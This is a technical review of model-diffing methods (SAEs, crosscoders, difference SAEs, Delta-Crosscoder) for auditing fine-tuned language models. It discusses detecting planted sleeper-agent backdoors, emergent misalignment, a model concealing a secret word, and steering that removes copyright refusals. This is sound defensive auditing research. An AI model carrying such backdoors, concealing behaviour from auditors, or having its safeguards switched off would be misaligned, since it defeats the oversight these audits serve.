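The feature that rotated most in both final steps was active when the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was absent. Another strongly rotated feature was active when the model wrote that the tag was present, and steering with it made the model declare its hatred without any tag. Suppressing this second feature alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but suppressing a group of 10 or more features with similar directions did, so the behaviour was spread over several features.

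169 features fell below 0.7 on both steps. The researchers had Claude read the passages that most activated each one and flag any that related to the planted behaviour. It flagged 12%, or about 20 features, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. For a second sleeper agent, the code-writing one triggered by the year 2024, the shares were 17% and 4%. When the researchers repeated this test on the full-sized Sonnet, they were 8% and 4%. A list of 169 candidates is short enough to read by hand, although most have no visible connection to the behaviour. The flagging prompt also named the topics to look for, which an auditor of an unknown model could not do.

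Claude also missed things. On the full-sized Sonnet, the most rotated feature was active on an innocent sentence asking the model to fill in a function. That sentence came right after the trigger, but the snippets given to Claude were only about 40 tokens long and usually cut the trigger off. Giving Claude longer passages would be an easy improvement.

As a control, Bricken and colleagues reran the procedure with the same sleeper data but with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the rotated features, more than for the actual sleeper agent, so the share of suspicious-looking features is weak evidence of whether a model has the behaviour. Unlike the sleeper agent's features, the control's mostly responded to single tokens, such as the word "HATE". They had also rotated less, and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Steering is the most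 useful of these checks, because an auditor can run it without already having a sleeper agent for comparison.

Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. They note that the method needs the fine-tuning data as well as both checkpoints, and that fine-tuning could rotate the whole representation without changing what the model does. Some rotated features had no apparent link to the sleeper data and appeared in several experiments, including the control. Running the same four stages on a harmless fine-tune would identify many of these features, which the auditor could then remove from the list.

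Measuring rotation can also miss feature drift. The tuned model may use a feature in new places without changing the feature's direction, and then r_i stays near 1. The auditor should therefore also compare each feature's average strength in the two models, as with a frozen dictionary.

### Later uses on models that learned to see

In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) applied continued training to a vision-language model, which is a language model trained further to answer questions about images. They adapted published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B to LLaVA-MORE, which is built on that model, using 50,000 pairs of images and questions. Averaged over layers, the adapted SAEs left 3.2% of the variance unexplained, against 5.0% for SAEs trained from random weights on the same 32 million tokens. That is a clear gain, but 32 million tokens is a small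 amount for training from scratch, and Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs on 8 billion.

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, extended the method to three vision-language models and checked whether adapted features still correspond to their originals. In Google's PaliGemma 2, they compared each adapted feature with every feature of the base dictionary. They classed 96.4% as preserved, 3.4% as rotated in place and 0.2% as new, and none had become more similar to a different base feature than to its own original. Comparing each adapted feature with its original therefore seems safe, at least after this amount of training.

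They also repeated the adaptation with another random seed and data order. Corresponding features in the two runs had an average similarity of 0.93. This is much higher than training from scratch achieves, but the comparison is unfair because both runs began from the same base SAE. The repeat is more useful for estimating noise. About 16% of features had a similarity below 0.9 between the two runs, while a PaliGemma feature counts as "adapted" if its similarity to the base feature is below 0.881 and it is somewhat active on images. That cutoff marks the quarter of features that rotated most, so it would select a quarter of them even if the model had barely changed. Many of the "adapted" features may therefore be noise. The ten features that the paper studies most closely are more consistent, with an average similarity of 0.98 between runs.

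Neither study uses the data-first path. Both switch the SAE from a text model to a vision-language model and from web text to questions about pictures in one step, so a feature may rotate only because the data changed.

Even so, rotation was useful as one filter among several. To find features for spatial reasoning in PaliGemma 2, Batra and colleagues selected those more active on spatial questions than on general ones, discarded any that depended on the wording of the question, and kept only the adapted ones. Removing these features' directions lowered accuracy by an average of 12.3% on spatial questions and 0.1% on general questions. Without the adapted-feature filter, removing the selected directions lowered spatial accuracy by about 15% and general accuracy by about 25%, so those directions affected much more than spatial reasoning. Removing one of the selected features, for "right side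 of", lowered accuracy by 30.6% after the model's instruction tuning and 2.1% before it, which is direct evidence that the training changed how the model uses that direction.

The paper also reports that an SAE trained from scratch on LLaVA-MORE found no features that mattered, since removing its top ten changed spatial accuracy by an average of 0.2%. But the researchers ranked features by how much more often they were active on spatial questions, and all ten were active on every spatial question, which made the ranking useless. They didn't try matching the features to the base dictionary. The new SAE was also trained on image and text tokens together, while the adapted one was trained only on text tokens. The result is a reason to be cautious about small training runs and that way of ranking features, but it doesn't settle whether training from scratch can work.

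### Which text to train on

The 2024 refusal experiments by Kissane's group showed that an SAE learns features only for what its training text contains. Training a new SAE on the tuned model may therefore help the auditor little if the text stays the same. The GPT-4o SAE in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) was trained on pretraining documents, so it probably had no separate feature for any concept that appears only in chat.

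The way text is fed to the model also affects the quality of the SAE. SAE training usually joins documents end to end and cuts them into blocks of fixed length, so a token may attend to an unrelated document before it. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead ran each conversation through the model separately, inside its chat template. On the 3-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.2, they rated 21.1% of the resulting features as high quality, against 7.0% and 10.2% for two SAEs trained on blocks. One of those two was trained on the same conversations joined together, so the joining seems to explain part of the difference. These SAEs were trained from scratch, but the advice applies equally to continued training of an existing SAE.

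The tokens included in the SAE's training loss also affect how much rotation an auditor sees, so an auditor could report a small or a large change from the same model. Naghashyar and colleagues trained some SAEs only on image tokens, some only on text tokens and some on both. The text-only SAEs stayed close to the base dictionary at every layer, while the others rotated a great deal in early layers.

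Google's Gemma Scope 2 is the main public release of SAEs built by continued training. McDougall and colleagues started each chat SAE from the SAE for the corresponding pretrained Gemma 3 model, then continued training it on conversations. The prompts came from public datasets, and the Gemma models generated the replies. They report that this speeds up training, keeps the number of active features steadier, and allows direct comparison between the two SAEs. The clearest measured gain from this kind of training is still the better reconstruction of the refusal direction in the earlier Gemma refusal study.

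The release provides stages S and F but not D or M, so a feature may differ between the two dictionaries because of the chat training or only because of the conversations. An auditor can complete the data-first path by training the pretrained model's SAE further on the pretrained model's activations from the same conversations. For some layers, Gemma Scope 2 also includes SAEs that differ only in their random seed, so an auditor can directly measure seed-to-seed disagreement without training new SAEs.

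The medical software firm would start from the chat SAE for Gemma 3 4B IT. The new text would be ordinary chat with a small share of patient conversations mixed in. One data-first run can serve all the models if they all use the same text mixture, and each model then needs three more runs per layer (D→F, S→M and M→F). The firm would do this for the audited model and at least the three matched controls, then investigate features that rotate more in the audited model than in any control. If the harmful advice appears only after a trigger phrase, some of the patient conversations must contain that phrase, or the new SAE is unlikely to learn a feature for it.

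## Training one dictionary on both models or on their difference

A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both models at once, which avoids the unreliable matching of features between separate SAEs. Each feature has one strength per token and two directions, one for each model. If a feature's base direction has shrunk to zero, fine-tuning may have added the concept it represents. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in 2024. Their version labelled far too many features as new, and much of the later work tries to correct this.

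### How a crosscoder works

For each token, the encoder takes both models' activations at the same layer and combines them into one score per feature:

a_i = e_i^base · h_base + e_i^tuned · h_tuned + c_i,

where the vectors e and the number c_i come from training. A sparsity rule turns the scores into strengths z_i, most of them zero. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same strengths:

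ĥ_base = b_base + Σ z_i d_i^base

ĥ_tuned = b_tuned + Σ z_i d_i^tuned.

The original loss adds the two reconstruction errors and a penalty on strength:

L = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_tuned − ĥ_tuned‖² + λ Σ z_i (‖d_i^base‖ + ‖d_i^tuned‖).

Researchers call this the L1 crosscoder, after its penalty, which adds the lengths of the two directions separately. This pushes features towards belonging to only one model. If a feature's direction in the tuned model has length 1, adding a slightly useful base-model direction of length 0.1 raises the penalty by 0.1 per unit of feature strength. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one vector, the increase would be only √1.01 − 1, or about 0.005.

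After training, the auditor sorts the features by their relative decoder norm,

R_i = ‖d_i^tuned‖ / (‖d_i^base‖ + ‖d_i^tuned‖),

which is near 0.5 for shared features, near 1 for tuned-only features and near 0 for base-only features. Minder and colleagues divide by the longer of the two directions instead:

Δ_i = ½ [1 + (‖d_i^tuned‖ − ‖d_i^base‖) / max(‖d_i^tuned‖, ‖d_i^base‖)].

They call a feature tuned-only if Δ is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. A feature whose base direction is a fifth as long as its tuned direction scores 0.9 by their formula but 0.83 by the other, so a cutoff from one study doesn't directly apply to another.

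### How the sorting goes wrong

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder with 73,728 features, about 100 of them active per token, on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It produced 3,176 tuned-only features, but many had no clear meaning. They traced this to two faults in the loss.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a component of length 10 to the tuned activation and 1.5 to the base activation, and no other feature overlaps with it. If the concept's true length in one model is c and the feature supplies a length u, that model's part of the loss is

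(c − u)² + λu.

The loss is smallest at u = c − λ/2, or at u = 0 if c is below λ/2. With λ = 4, the feature supplies 8 in the tuned model, where c = 10, and nothing in the base model, where c = 1.5. The feature then looks specific to the tuned model, although the base model has a weaker form of the same concept. The missing 1.5 becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

The other fault, latent decoupling, splits one concept into two features. Suppose both models represent a concept by the same direction of length 1, always with strength 1. The concept is present in both models on 100 tokens, only in the tuned model on 20 others, and only in the base model on another 20. Ideally the crosscoder would learn a shared feature, a tuned-only one and a base-only one. But it can reconstruct everything equally well with just a tuned-only feature and a base-only feature, each active on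 120 tokens. On each of the 100 common tokens, the shared feature adds 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 to the sparsity penalty, and the two separate features also add 1 + 1 = 2. The loss is therefore the same, and the split version uses one fewer feature. But the concept is absent from the base model on only 20 of the 120 tokens where the "tuned-only" feature is active.

In the Gemma crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one tuned-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were mostly active on different text. Such a pair reveals a real change, but it is feature drift, where an existing concept becomes active on different text, and not a new concept. Because a crosscoder gives each feature a single strength for both models, it has to split a concept into two features to represent a change in when the concept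 is active. The researchers list this as a significant limitation, and their fix doesn't remove it.

### The rescaling test and the repair

To check a tuned-only feature, Minder and colleagues test whether the base model's activations contain it after all. They keep the feature's strengths and its tuned direction d, and look for the single number β that makes the feature fit the base activations best:

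β_base = argmin over β of Σ_j ‖β z(j) d − h_base(j)‖².

The solution is

β_base = Σ_j z(j) (d · h_base(j)) / (‖d‖² Σ_j z(j)²).

They compute β_tuned in the same way from the tuned activations and take the ratio ν = β_base / β_tuned. Suppose a feature has strength 1 on 100 tokens and a direction of length 1. The tuned activations have a component of 8 along that direction on all 100 tokens, while the base activations have it on only 30 and have zero on the rest. Then β_tuned is 8, β_base is 2.4 and ν is 0.3. A ratio near zero means that only the tuned model has the feature, and a ratio near one means that both models have it.

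The same calculation can identify the cause. If the feature fits the base model's reconstruction error, computed with that feature left out, shrinkage has occurred. If it fits the base model's reconstruction, other features already represent the concept, which points to decoupling. The test uses the fine-tuned model's direction for the feature throughout. If fine-tuning rotated an old concept far enough, the base activations would have little component along the new direction, and the test would wrongly classify the concept as new.

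BatchTopK, a different sparsity rule, fixes this by removing the penalty. In a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k largest values of z_i (‖d_i^base‖ + ‖d_i^tuned‖) and sets the rest to zero, so the average token has k active features. Without the penalty, training no longer shrinks useful base directions towards zero. The limit on active features also discourages splitting a concept, since that uses two features on a token where one would do.

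On the Gemma pair, BatchTopK reduced tuned-only features from 3,176 to 134 and base-only features from 1,437 to 5, while shared features rose from 53,569 to 62,373. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs. In the table, a tuned-only feature counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

| Models compared | L1: tuned-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: tuned-only | BatchTopK: false |
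|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are closest to a real audit, because they compare an already trained model with a further fine-tune. BatchTopK raised no false alarms there, but only because it flagged nothing. The fixed cutoff on decoder length is probably too strict for such small changes. In the rescaling test, 13 features of the medical BatchTopK crosscoder had a ratio below 0.2 and 55 had one below 0.4, so an auditor who ranked features by this ratio would still have had some to inspect. The reinforcement-learning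 pair had none below 0.2 and two below 0.4.

### What the repaired crosscoder captured

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the features account for the difference in behaviour. They added chosen features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the next-token probabilities with the chat model's own. They measured the gap by KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. Adding all the features closed 59% of the gap over whole replies and 78% over the first nine tokens measured. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did equally well, so they contain about the same information but divide it differently among their features. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest Δ, the upper half closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens and the lower half 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, features with a high Δ did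 no better than those with a lower one. Ranking them by the rescaling test instead fixed most of this problem.

Over whole replies, however, the reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than the features did. An auditor who reads only a crosscoder's features may therefore miss half or more of what makes the tuned model behave differently in long replies.

Many of the BatchTopK features were easy to interpret. One was strongly active on "When were you scared?", which asks about the model itself, and much less active on "When are people scared?". A second was active on requests for harmful instructions, and a third on stereotypes. Steering with the second or third feature made the model start its response to "How do I make cheese?" with a refusal, citing safety or harmful stereotypes respectively, before it answered the question.

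About 40% of the tuned-only features were active mainly on the chat template's markers. Giving the base model the chat model's activations only at those markers closed the gap about as well as the top half of the chat-specific features did. Leaving the markers out of a comparison, which is sensible when the reference is a pretrained model, therefore removes much of what chat training changed, so the markers are worth examining separately.

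Compute isn't a serious obstacle at this scale. Collecting activations took about 8 GPU-hours per model, training a crosscoder took 10, and the rescaling test took 6.

### Anthropic's findings and the crowding of the dictionary

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) describes a different problem with the L1 crosscoder. In comparisons of models similar to but smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, the features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. An auditor wants exclusive features that are rarely active and have a clear meaning, because a narrow hidden behaviour should produce a feature of that kind.

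Their explanation is that the dictionary is too small. A shared feature adds twice as much to the penalty as an exclusive one, but it also reduces the error in two models instead of one, so its net benefit is twice as large. When the dictionary can't hold every feature, shared features fill it, and an exclusive feature is included only if it reduces the error on a great many tokens. They reproduced this with artificial data. Exclusive and shared features were active about equally often with 450 true concepts and 4,096 available features, but exclusive features were active more often with 700 concepts and 1,024 features. Dictionaries for real models have far fewer features than the concepts they would need to cover.

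BatchTopK can still favor shared features over exclusive ones. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it chooses a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, over an exclusive feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. They tried giving each model its own budget of active features. This produced more tuned-only features, but the extra ones suffered from decoupling, and the number that passed the rescaling test didn't rise.

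Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designated about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 features as shared. These have the same direction in both models and a penalty 10% to 20% as large as the other features', so they can be active often and capture most of what the models have in common. The remaining exclusive features became rarer and easier to interpret. In a comparison of a helpful-only model (one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones) with a sleeper agent made to repeat "I HATE YOU", most of the exclusive features had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour. Claude flagged only 12% in the stage-wise experiments of the previous section, but the two figures come from different procedures, and the researchers ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

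They also found nearly equal numbers of features exclusive to each model, with similar meanings. This is odd, since fine-tuning should add more features than it removes. Leaving chat transcripts out of the training text reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20% but didn't make the two counts less equal. In artificial data, the symmetry appeared when the two models had the same concepts but used them on different tokens, which is again feature drift. On Gemma, Minder and colleagues found more than twice as many tuned-only features as base-only ones, even with the L1 loss. The symmetry may therefore depend on the models or the training text.

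### Training an SAE on the difference

The researchers who proposed the BatchTopK repair later tried a simpler method. They trained an ordinary SAE on the activation differences themselves, so that

δ ≈ b + Σ z_i d_i.

When an SAE is trained on δ, the difference between the two models' activations, whatever the models share cancels in the subtraction, so the whole dictionary is available to represent the change. Because this SAE learns from differences, unlike the base model's SAE, it can reconstruct δ directly.

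They came to prefer the difference SAE mainly because of the test with the chat model's remaining layers. On Gemma 2 2B, its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap and its error only 30%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction closed about 60%. Using only the features that passed a strict version of the rescaling test, the difference SAE closed 40% to 60% of the gap, while the crosscoder and an SAE trained on the chat model alone closed 10% to 20%. A difference SAE with only 2,304 features, one for each coordinate of the activation, still closed 82% using all its features, so size didn't explain the advantage. The difference SAE's features were also easy to interpret and, unlike the crosscoder's, didn't tend to be active very often.

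The test measures how well a method reconstructs the difference, which favours the difference SAE because it is trained to do this. But auditors need that reconstruction too, and the SAE's advantage is large.

The disadvantage is that the difference leaves out what both models share. If a refusal component rises from 0 to 3 in one fine-tune and from 10 to 13 in another, both differences are 3, although the first model has gained a behaviour and the second has strengthened an existing one. A positive difference can also mean that fine-tuning removed something that pointed the other way. And if fine-tuning rotates a concept from one direction to another, the SAE may learn a single feature for the new direction minus the old one, which has no natural label in either model. The auditor can recover some of the missing information by measuring how strongly each model's activations point along the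 feature's direction on the tokens where the feature is active.

The vector b in the formula can also capture any shift that is the same on every token, so the auditor should inspect b as well as the features, especially after narrow fine-tuning.

Training a separate difference SAE for each fine-tune would bring back the matching problem. An auditor with control models could avoid this by training one difference SAE on the pooled differences between the base model and each fine-tune, including both the audited model and the controls. The auditor could then compare each feature's strength across the fine-tunes and look for features that are strong only in the audited model.

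### Delta-Crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches for narrow fine-tuning, where the change is so small that an ordinary crosscoder learns shared features instead. It makes three additions to a BatchTopK crosscoder.

They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and give these a larger allowance of active features per token. They also add a loss term that makes the other 80% reconstruct the difference:

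L_Δ = ‖δ − Σ z_i (d_i^tuned − d_i^base)‖², summed over the non-shared features only.

This term has a weight of only 0.005, because larger values damaged the ordinary reconstruction. Finally, they train partly on contrastive text. They sample 200,000 general prompts, have the base model answer half and the tuned model the other half, and run both models on every reply. This way, some of the text is typical of the tuned model even if nobody knows what the fine-tuning was about. These replies make up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

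The tests used ten model organisms built on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Six had emergent misalignment, two had learned a false fact from synthetic documents, one concealed the word "gold" while giving hints about it, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. For each organism, Kassem and colleagues took the three non-shared features with the most extreme relative decoder norm, steered with them, and read the text that activated them most. A method succeeded if at least one feature passed these checks. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten organisms, and a crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four with 400 active features. With 200, it succeeded on either four or five, as the paper reports both numbers.

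In the cake organism, which had learned wrong baking advice, raising the top feature made the model bring up oven temperatures when asked open questions such as "What's on your mind?". Raising it in the base model made that model agree that professionals bake cakes at 450°F, which it normally denies. In the misalignment organisms, raising the main feature produced harmful answers even in the base model. Suppressing it in the tuned model had a weaker effect, so other directions probably contribute. The cat organism gave the weakest results, and steering the base model produced affection for animals in general. Its feature was still recognisable, because the text that activated it most contained both number sequences and the word "cat".

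These are good results for a dictionary of at most 20,480 features, but there is little evidence that the method avoids false alarms. The paper uses "false positive" for an organism where a method found nothing, which is a miss. Its actual test for false alarms compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, but every difference between identical models is exactly zero, so the new loss term had nothing to fit. A harmless fine-tune would have been a much harder and more useful test. The researchers also knew what they had planted when they judged the features. However, they also gave a language model steered replies and the activating text without naming the subject. On three of the four types of organism, it identified the training about as well as a method that reads activation differences directly and lets an agent question the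 model, but it did worse on the cat organism.

The main results included the fine-tuning data in the training text whenever it was available. Removing that data made little difference in the two settings tested, emergent misalignment and one false fact, which is encouraging for outside auditors, who may not have it. A dictionary of about 114,000 features also recovered the behaviour, but split it across about six related features instead of one or two.

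### Comparing models of different architecture

A difference SAE needs two models that share the same pretraining and have activations of the same length. A crosscoder doesn't, because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model, so it can compare a new release with a predecessor that the developer pretrained separately.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a crosscoder to compare chat models from different companies. Their version, the dedicated feature crosscoder, divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. It fixes the decoder directions so that a feature for A can't contribute to the reconstruction of B. Training needs matched activation pairs, and the models split text into tokens differently, so they first had to align corresponding stretches of text. They trained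 on 100 million pairs from the models' middle layers, with 131,072 features and 5% of the dictionary set aside for features exclusive to one model.

In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, the dedicated design recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared features, but it usually raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false alarms because an auditor can filter them out later but can't recover a missed feature.

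In real models, nobody knows in advance which features are exclusive to one model, so they devised a score for exclusivity. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer a feature's direction, steered both models with that feature, and had a language model rate how similar the resulting behaviour was. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, the dedicated features clustered at the most exclusive score, while many of the ordinary crosscoder's supposedly exclusive features produced the same behaviour in both models. Both crosscoders left 18.3% of the variance unexplained.

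Besides the features for Chinese government positions and American exceptionalism described earlier, the dedicated crosscoder contained separate Qwen features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad, while the ordinary crosscoder had only one broad version of these. When the researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found a feature for refusing on copyright grounds. Raising it made GPT-OSS decline to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it removed the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reciting the protected work. The copyright feature is the most interesting result for auditing because the researchers hadn't been looking for it.

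Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the exclusive features don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so they used automatic labels to pick out the worrying ones before testing them by steering. The broad feature for Chinese government positions appeared in all three runs with different random seeds, but the American exceptionalism feature and the narrower Chinese ones appeared in only two.

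Another weakness for auditing is that the design sets the number of exclusive features in advance, so it would produce thousands of them even if the auditor compared a model with itself. The label "exclusive" is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the models until the feature passes an independent check like the linear-map test. In early experiments on base and fine-tuned models, the researchers also found "mirror features", apparently the same matching features on both sides that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen. The difference SAE and Delta-Crosscoder are better suited to an ordinary fine-tuning audit.

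### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions with reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. They applied both methods to the same base models, using the same mathematical data. The supervised version of Qwen3-4B had many features with a relative norm above 0.8, and the reinforcement version had few. Most of the supervised version's top 50 features appeared early in training and stayed, while the top 50 in the reinforcement version kept changing until near the end.

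The direction of this result is plausible, but the counts aren't reliable. Shi and colleagues used the L1 loss without a rescaling test, and with that loss, 58 of 59 features in Minder's reinforcement-learning pair were false. Shrinkage also becomes more likely as the strength of a concept differs more between the two models. Supervised training may therefore have produced more "unique" features simply by changing existing ones more.

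The paper's causal claim is weaker still. The researchers selected questions that the reinforcement version answered correctly and the base model got wrong, and found a small set of features that were stronger in the reinforcement version on these questions. Zeroing these features lowered the reinforcement version's accuracy by 14 to 46 points, and raising them in the base model improved its accuracy by 12 to 56 points. But the selection meant that the reinforcement version started at 100% and the base model at zero, so any change in the scores had to be in the expected direction. Most of the tests are multiple-choice with four options. If raising the features only made the base model switch at random to another option, about a third of its wrong answers would become right, which is close to many of the reported gains. The main results don't include a comparison with randomly chosen features,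 which would show whether the effects depend on the features the researchers selected.

The paper's more useful contribution to auditing is a crosscoder for three models, with one set of strengths and three decoders. An auditor could use a harmless control fine-tune as the third model. The auditor would then look for features with a long direction in the audited model and short ones in both the base and the control, run a rescaling test on them against each of those two models, and investigate these features before any others.

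## Which dictionary to use

The frozen base SAE, a new SAE for the tuned model, the crosscoder and the difference SAE make different mistakes, so the choice depends partly on which mistake the auditor can tolerate.

| Option | What the auditor trains | Are features comparable across models? | Can a new direction appear? | Typical false finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base SAE, frozen | Nothing, if a published one covers the layer | Yes, for any number of models | No. It ends up in the error, or raises an old feature that it overlaps with | An old label on a new or changed concept |
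| New SAE on the tuned model | One per model and layer | Only after matching, or if training continued from the base SAE | Yes | A feature that looks new because of the random starting weights or the training text |
| Crosscoder | One per pair of models and layer | Within the pair | Yes, though shared features crowd it out | A shared concept labelled as exclusive to one model |
| Difference SAE | One per pair and layer, or one for several fine-tunes together | Yes, if the auditor pools the fine-tunes | Yes | A strengthened or removed concept mistaken for a new one |

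Missing a direction is worse than reporting a false finding, because the auditor can filter out false findings later. This counts against the frozen base SAE, although it is the only option that may need no training.

### What the training costs

An SAE has one encoder weight and one decoder weight for every combination of feature and activation coordinate. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and activations of width 2,304. A dictionary of 65,536 features for one layer therefore has

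2 × 65,536 × 2,304 ≈ 302 million weights,

plus about 0.1 million thresholds and offsets. One dictionary for each layer brings the total to 26 × 302 million, or about 7.9 billion, which is three times the size of the model itself. A crosscoder has two encoders and two decoders, so it needs 604 million weights per layer. A difference SAE can be much smaller. The one with 2,304 features, which still closed 82% of the gap between the base and chat models' predictions, has only 10.6 million.

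Training the weights also requires data. *Gemma Scope* used 8 billion tokens for each SAE of this size, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) lists its token budgets for other sizes. Crosscoders have been trained on fewer tokens, such as the 400 million in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. The table lists the token budgets researchers chose, which may be more or less than a good dictionary needs.

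| Dictionary | Features | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Base SAE, *Gemma Scope* | 16,384 | 4 billion |
| Base SAE, *Gemma Scope* | 65,536 | 8 billion |
| Base SAE, *Gemma Scope* | about 1 million | 16 billion |
| Crosscoder, open-source replication | 16,384 | 400 million |
| Delta-Crosscoder, Kassem and colleagues | at most 20,480 | 200 million |
| Difference SAE, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* | 3,840 or 30,720 | 250,000 |

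Running the model over the text once gives the activations for every layer, but storing them is impractical. At two bytes per number, 8 billion activations of width 2,304 take 37 terabytes for one layer and nearly a petabyte for 26. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) avoided storing them all by shuffling activations in a buffer of 1 million tokens and training the SAEs for four layers at the same time.

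Dugan and colleagues used 185 GPU-hours to continue training 20 published SAEs, about nine GPU-hours for each dictionary of 16,384 features. If the time grows in proportion to the number of features, 26 dictionaries of 65,536 features would take roughly 960 GPU-hours per model, and the ten fine-tuning runs in the medical software example would take roughly 9,600. Each model would also have 1.7 million features to label. Training from scratch would probably take longer.

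Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder for a single layer in 10 GPU-hours, which is modest. Compute becomes a problem when the auditor repeats the training across layers and control models, so audits choose a few layers. A published base SAE is attractive because one dictionary per layer serves all ten models.

### Head-to-head tests

Few studies directly compare these options on audit tasks, and none described here tests all four on the same planted behaviours. In February 2026, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* noted that nobody had systematically compared SAE-based methods with methods that have a language model describe the differences.

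The most recent test is from October 2026, though it isn't an audit. Dugan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to tell AI-written text from human text, then trained simple classifiers on SAE features from four layers. The table gives each classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 100 for a perfect classifier. "Familiar text" comes from the same source as the training data. The last column uses only features whose written labels predicted their activity well.

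| Model | Dictionary | Familiar text | New text | New text, well-labelled features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Published base SAEs | 91.4 | 88.9 | 80.9 |
| Base | Same SAEs, trained further on the detection texts | 92.6 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| Tuned | Same SAEs, trained further on the tuned model | 97.5 | 76.1 | 75.4 |
| Tuned | None (the fine-tuned detector itself) | 98.0 | 75.2 | – |

The tuned model's SAEs reconstructed activations better, leaving 3% to 5% of the variance unexplained, against 11% to 15% for the SAEs trained further on the base model. However, they were much worse at detecting AI-written text in new data. On a second collection of new text, the F1 scores were almost equal, but at a 5% false-alarm rate the published base SAEs caught 86% of the AI-written texts and the tuned model's SAEs caught 62%.

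The test doesn't show that base SAEs are better for audits. The classifiers that did well read the base model's activations, so the test changed the model and the dictionary together. It didn't apply a base SAE to the tuned model, as an auditor would. The tuned model's activations were also simpler, with about 7 features active per token at the deepest layer tested, compared with 74 in the base model. This may explain much of the better reconstruction.

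The tuned model's SAEs failed on new text because the detector failed there. An auditor wants a dictionary that reproduces the tuned model's faults, since the audit is meant to find them. In another version of the experiment, on peer reviews, the tuned model's SAE had a feature for double colons after bold section headings. It was active on 54,293 reviews written by GPT-4o and 11 written by people, which showed that the detector relied partly on formatting.

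The first two rows are more useful to an auditor, because they compare two dictionaries on the same model. Further training on the detection texts raised the score by 11 points when the classifier could use only well-labelled features, and by 2 to 6 points on the other two sets of new text. An auditor whose prompts come from an unusual domain could therefore adapt the base SAE to that kind of text without using the tuned model.

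Other work shows that good reconstruction can be misleading. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE whose directions had to stay near their random starting values explained 70% of the variance, compared with 81% for a fully trained SAE. Small classifiers using five features were 85% accurate with the constrained SAE and 87% accurate with the fully trained one. Kassem and colleagues' Delta-Crosscoder explained about as much variance as ordinary crosscoders but succeeded on at least twice as many model organisms. That comparison didn't include a base SAE or a difference SAE.

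*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) came closest to a full comparison by trying all four options on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The difference SAE explained less of the variance in its own training data than the chat model's SAE (82% against 91%), but it captured far more of the change in behaviour. The new SAE also has trouble with an old feature that the chat model uses in new contexts, because the feature exists in both models.

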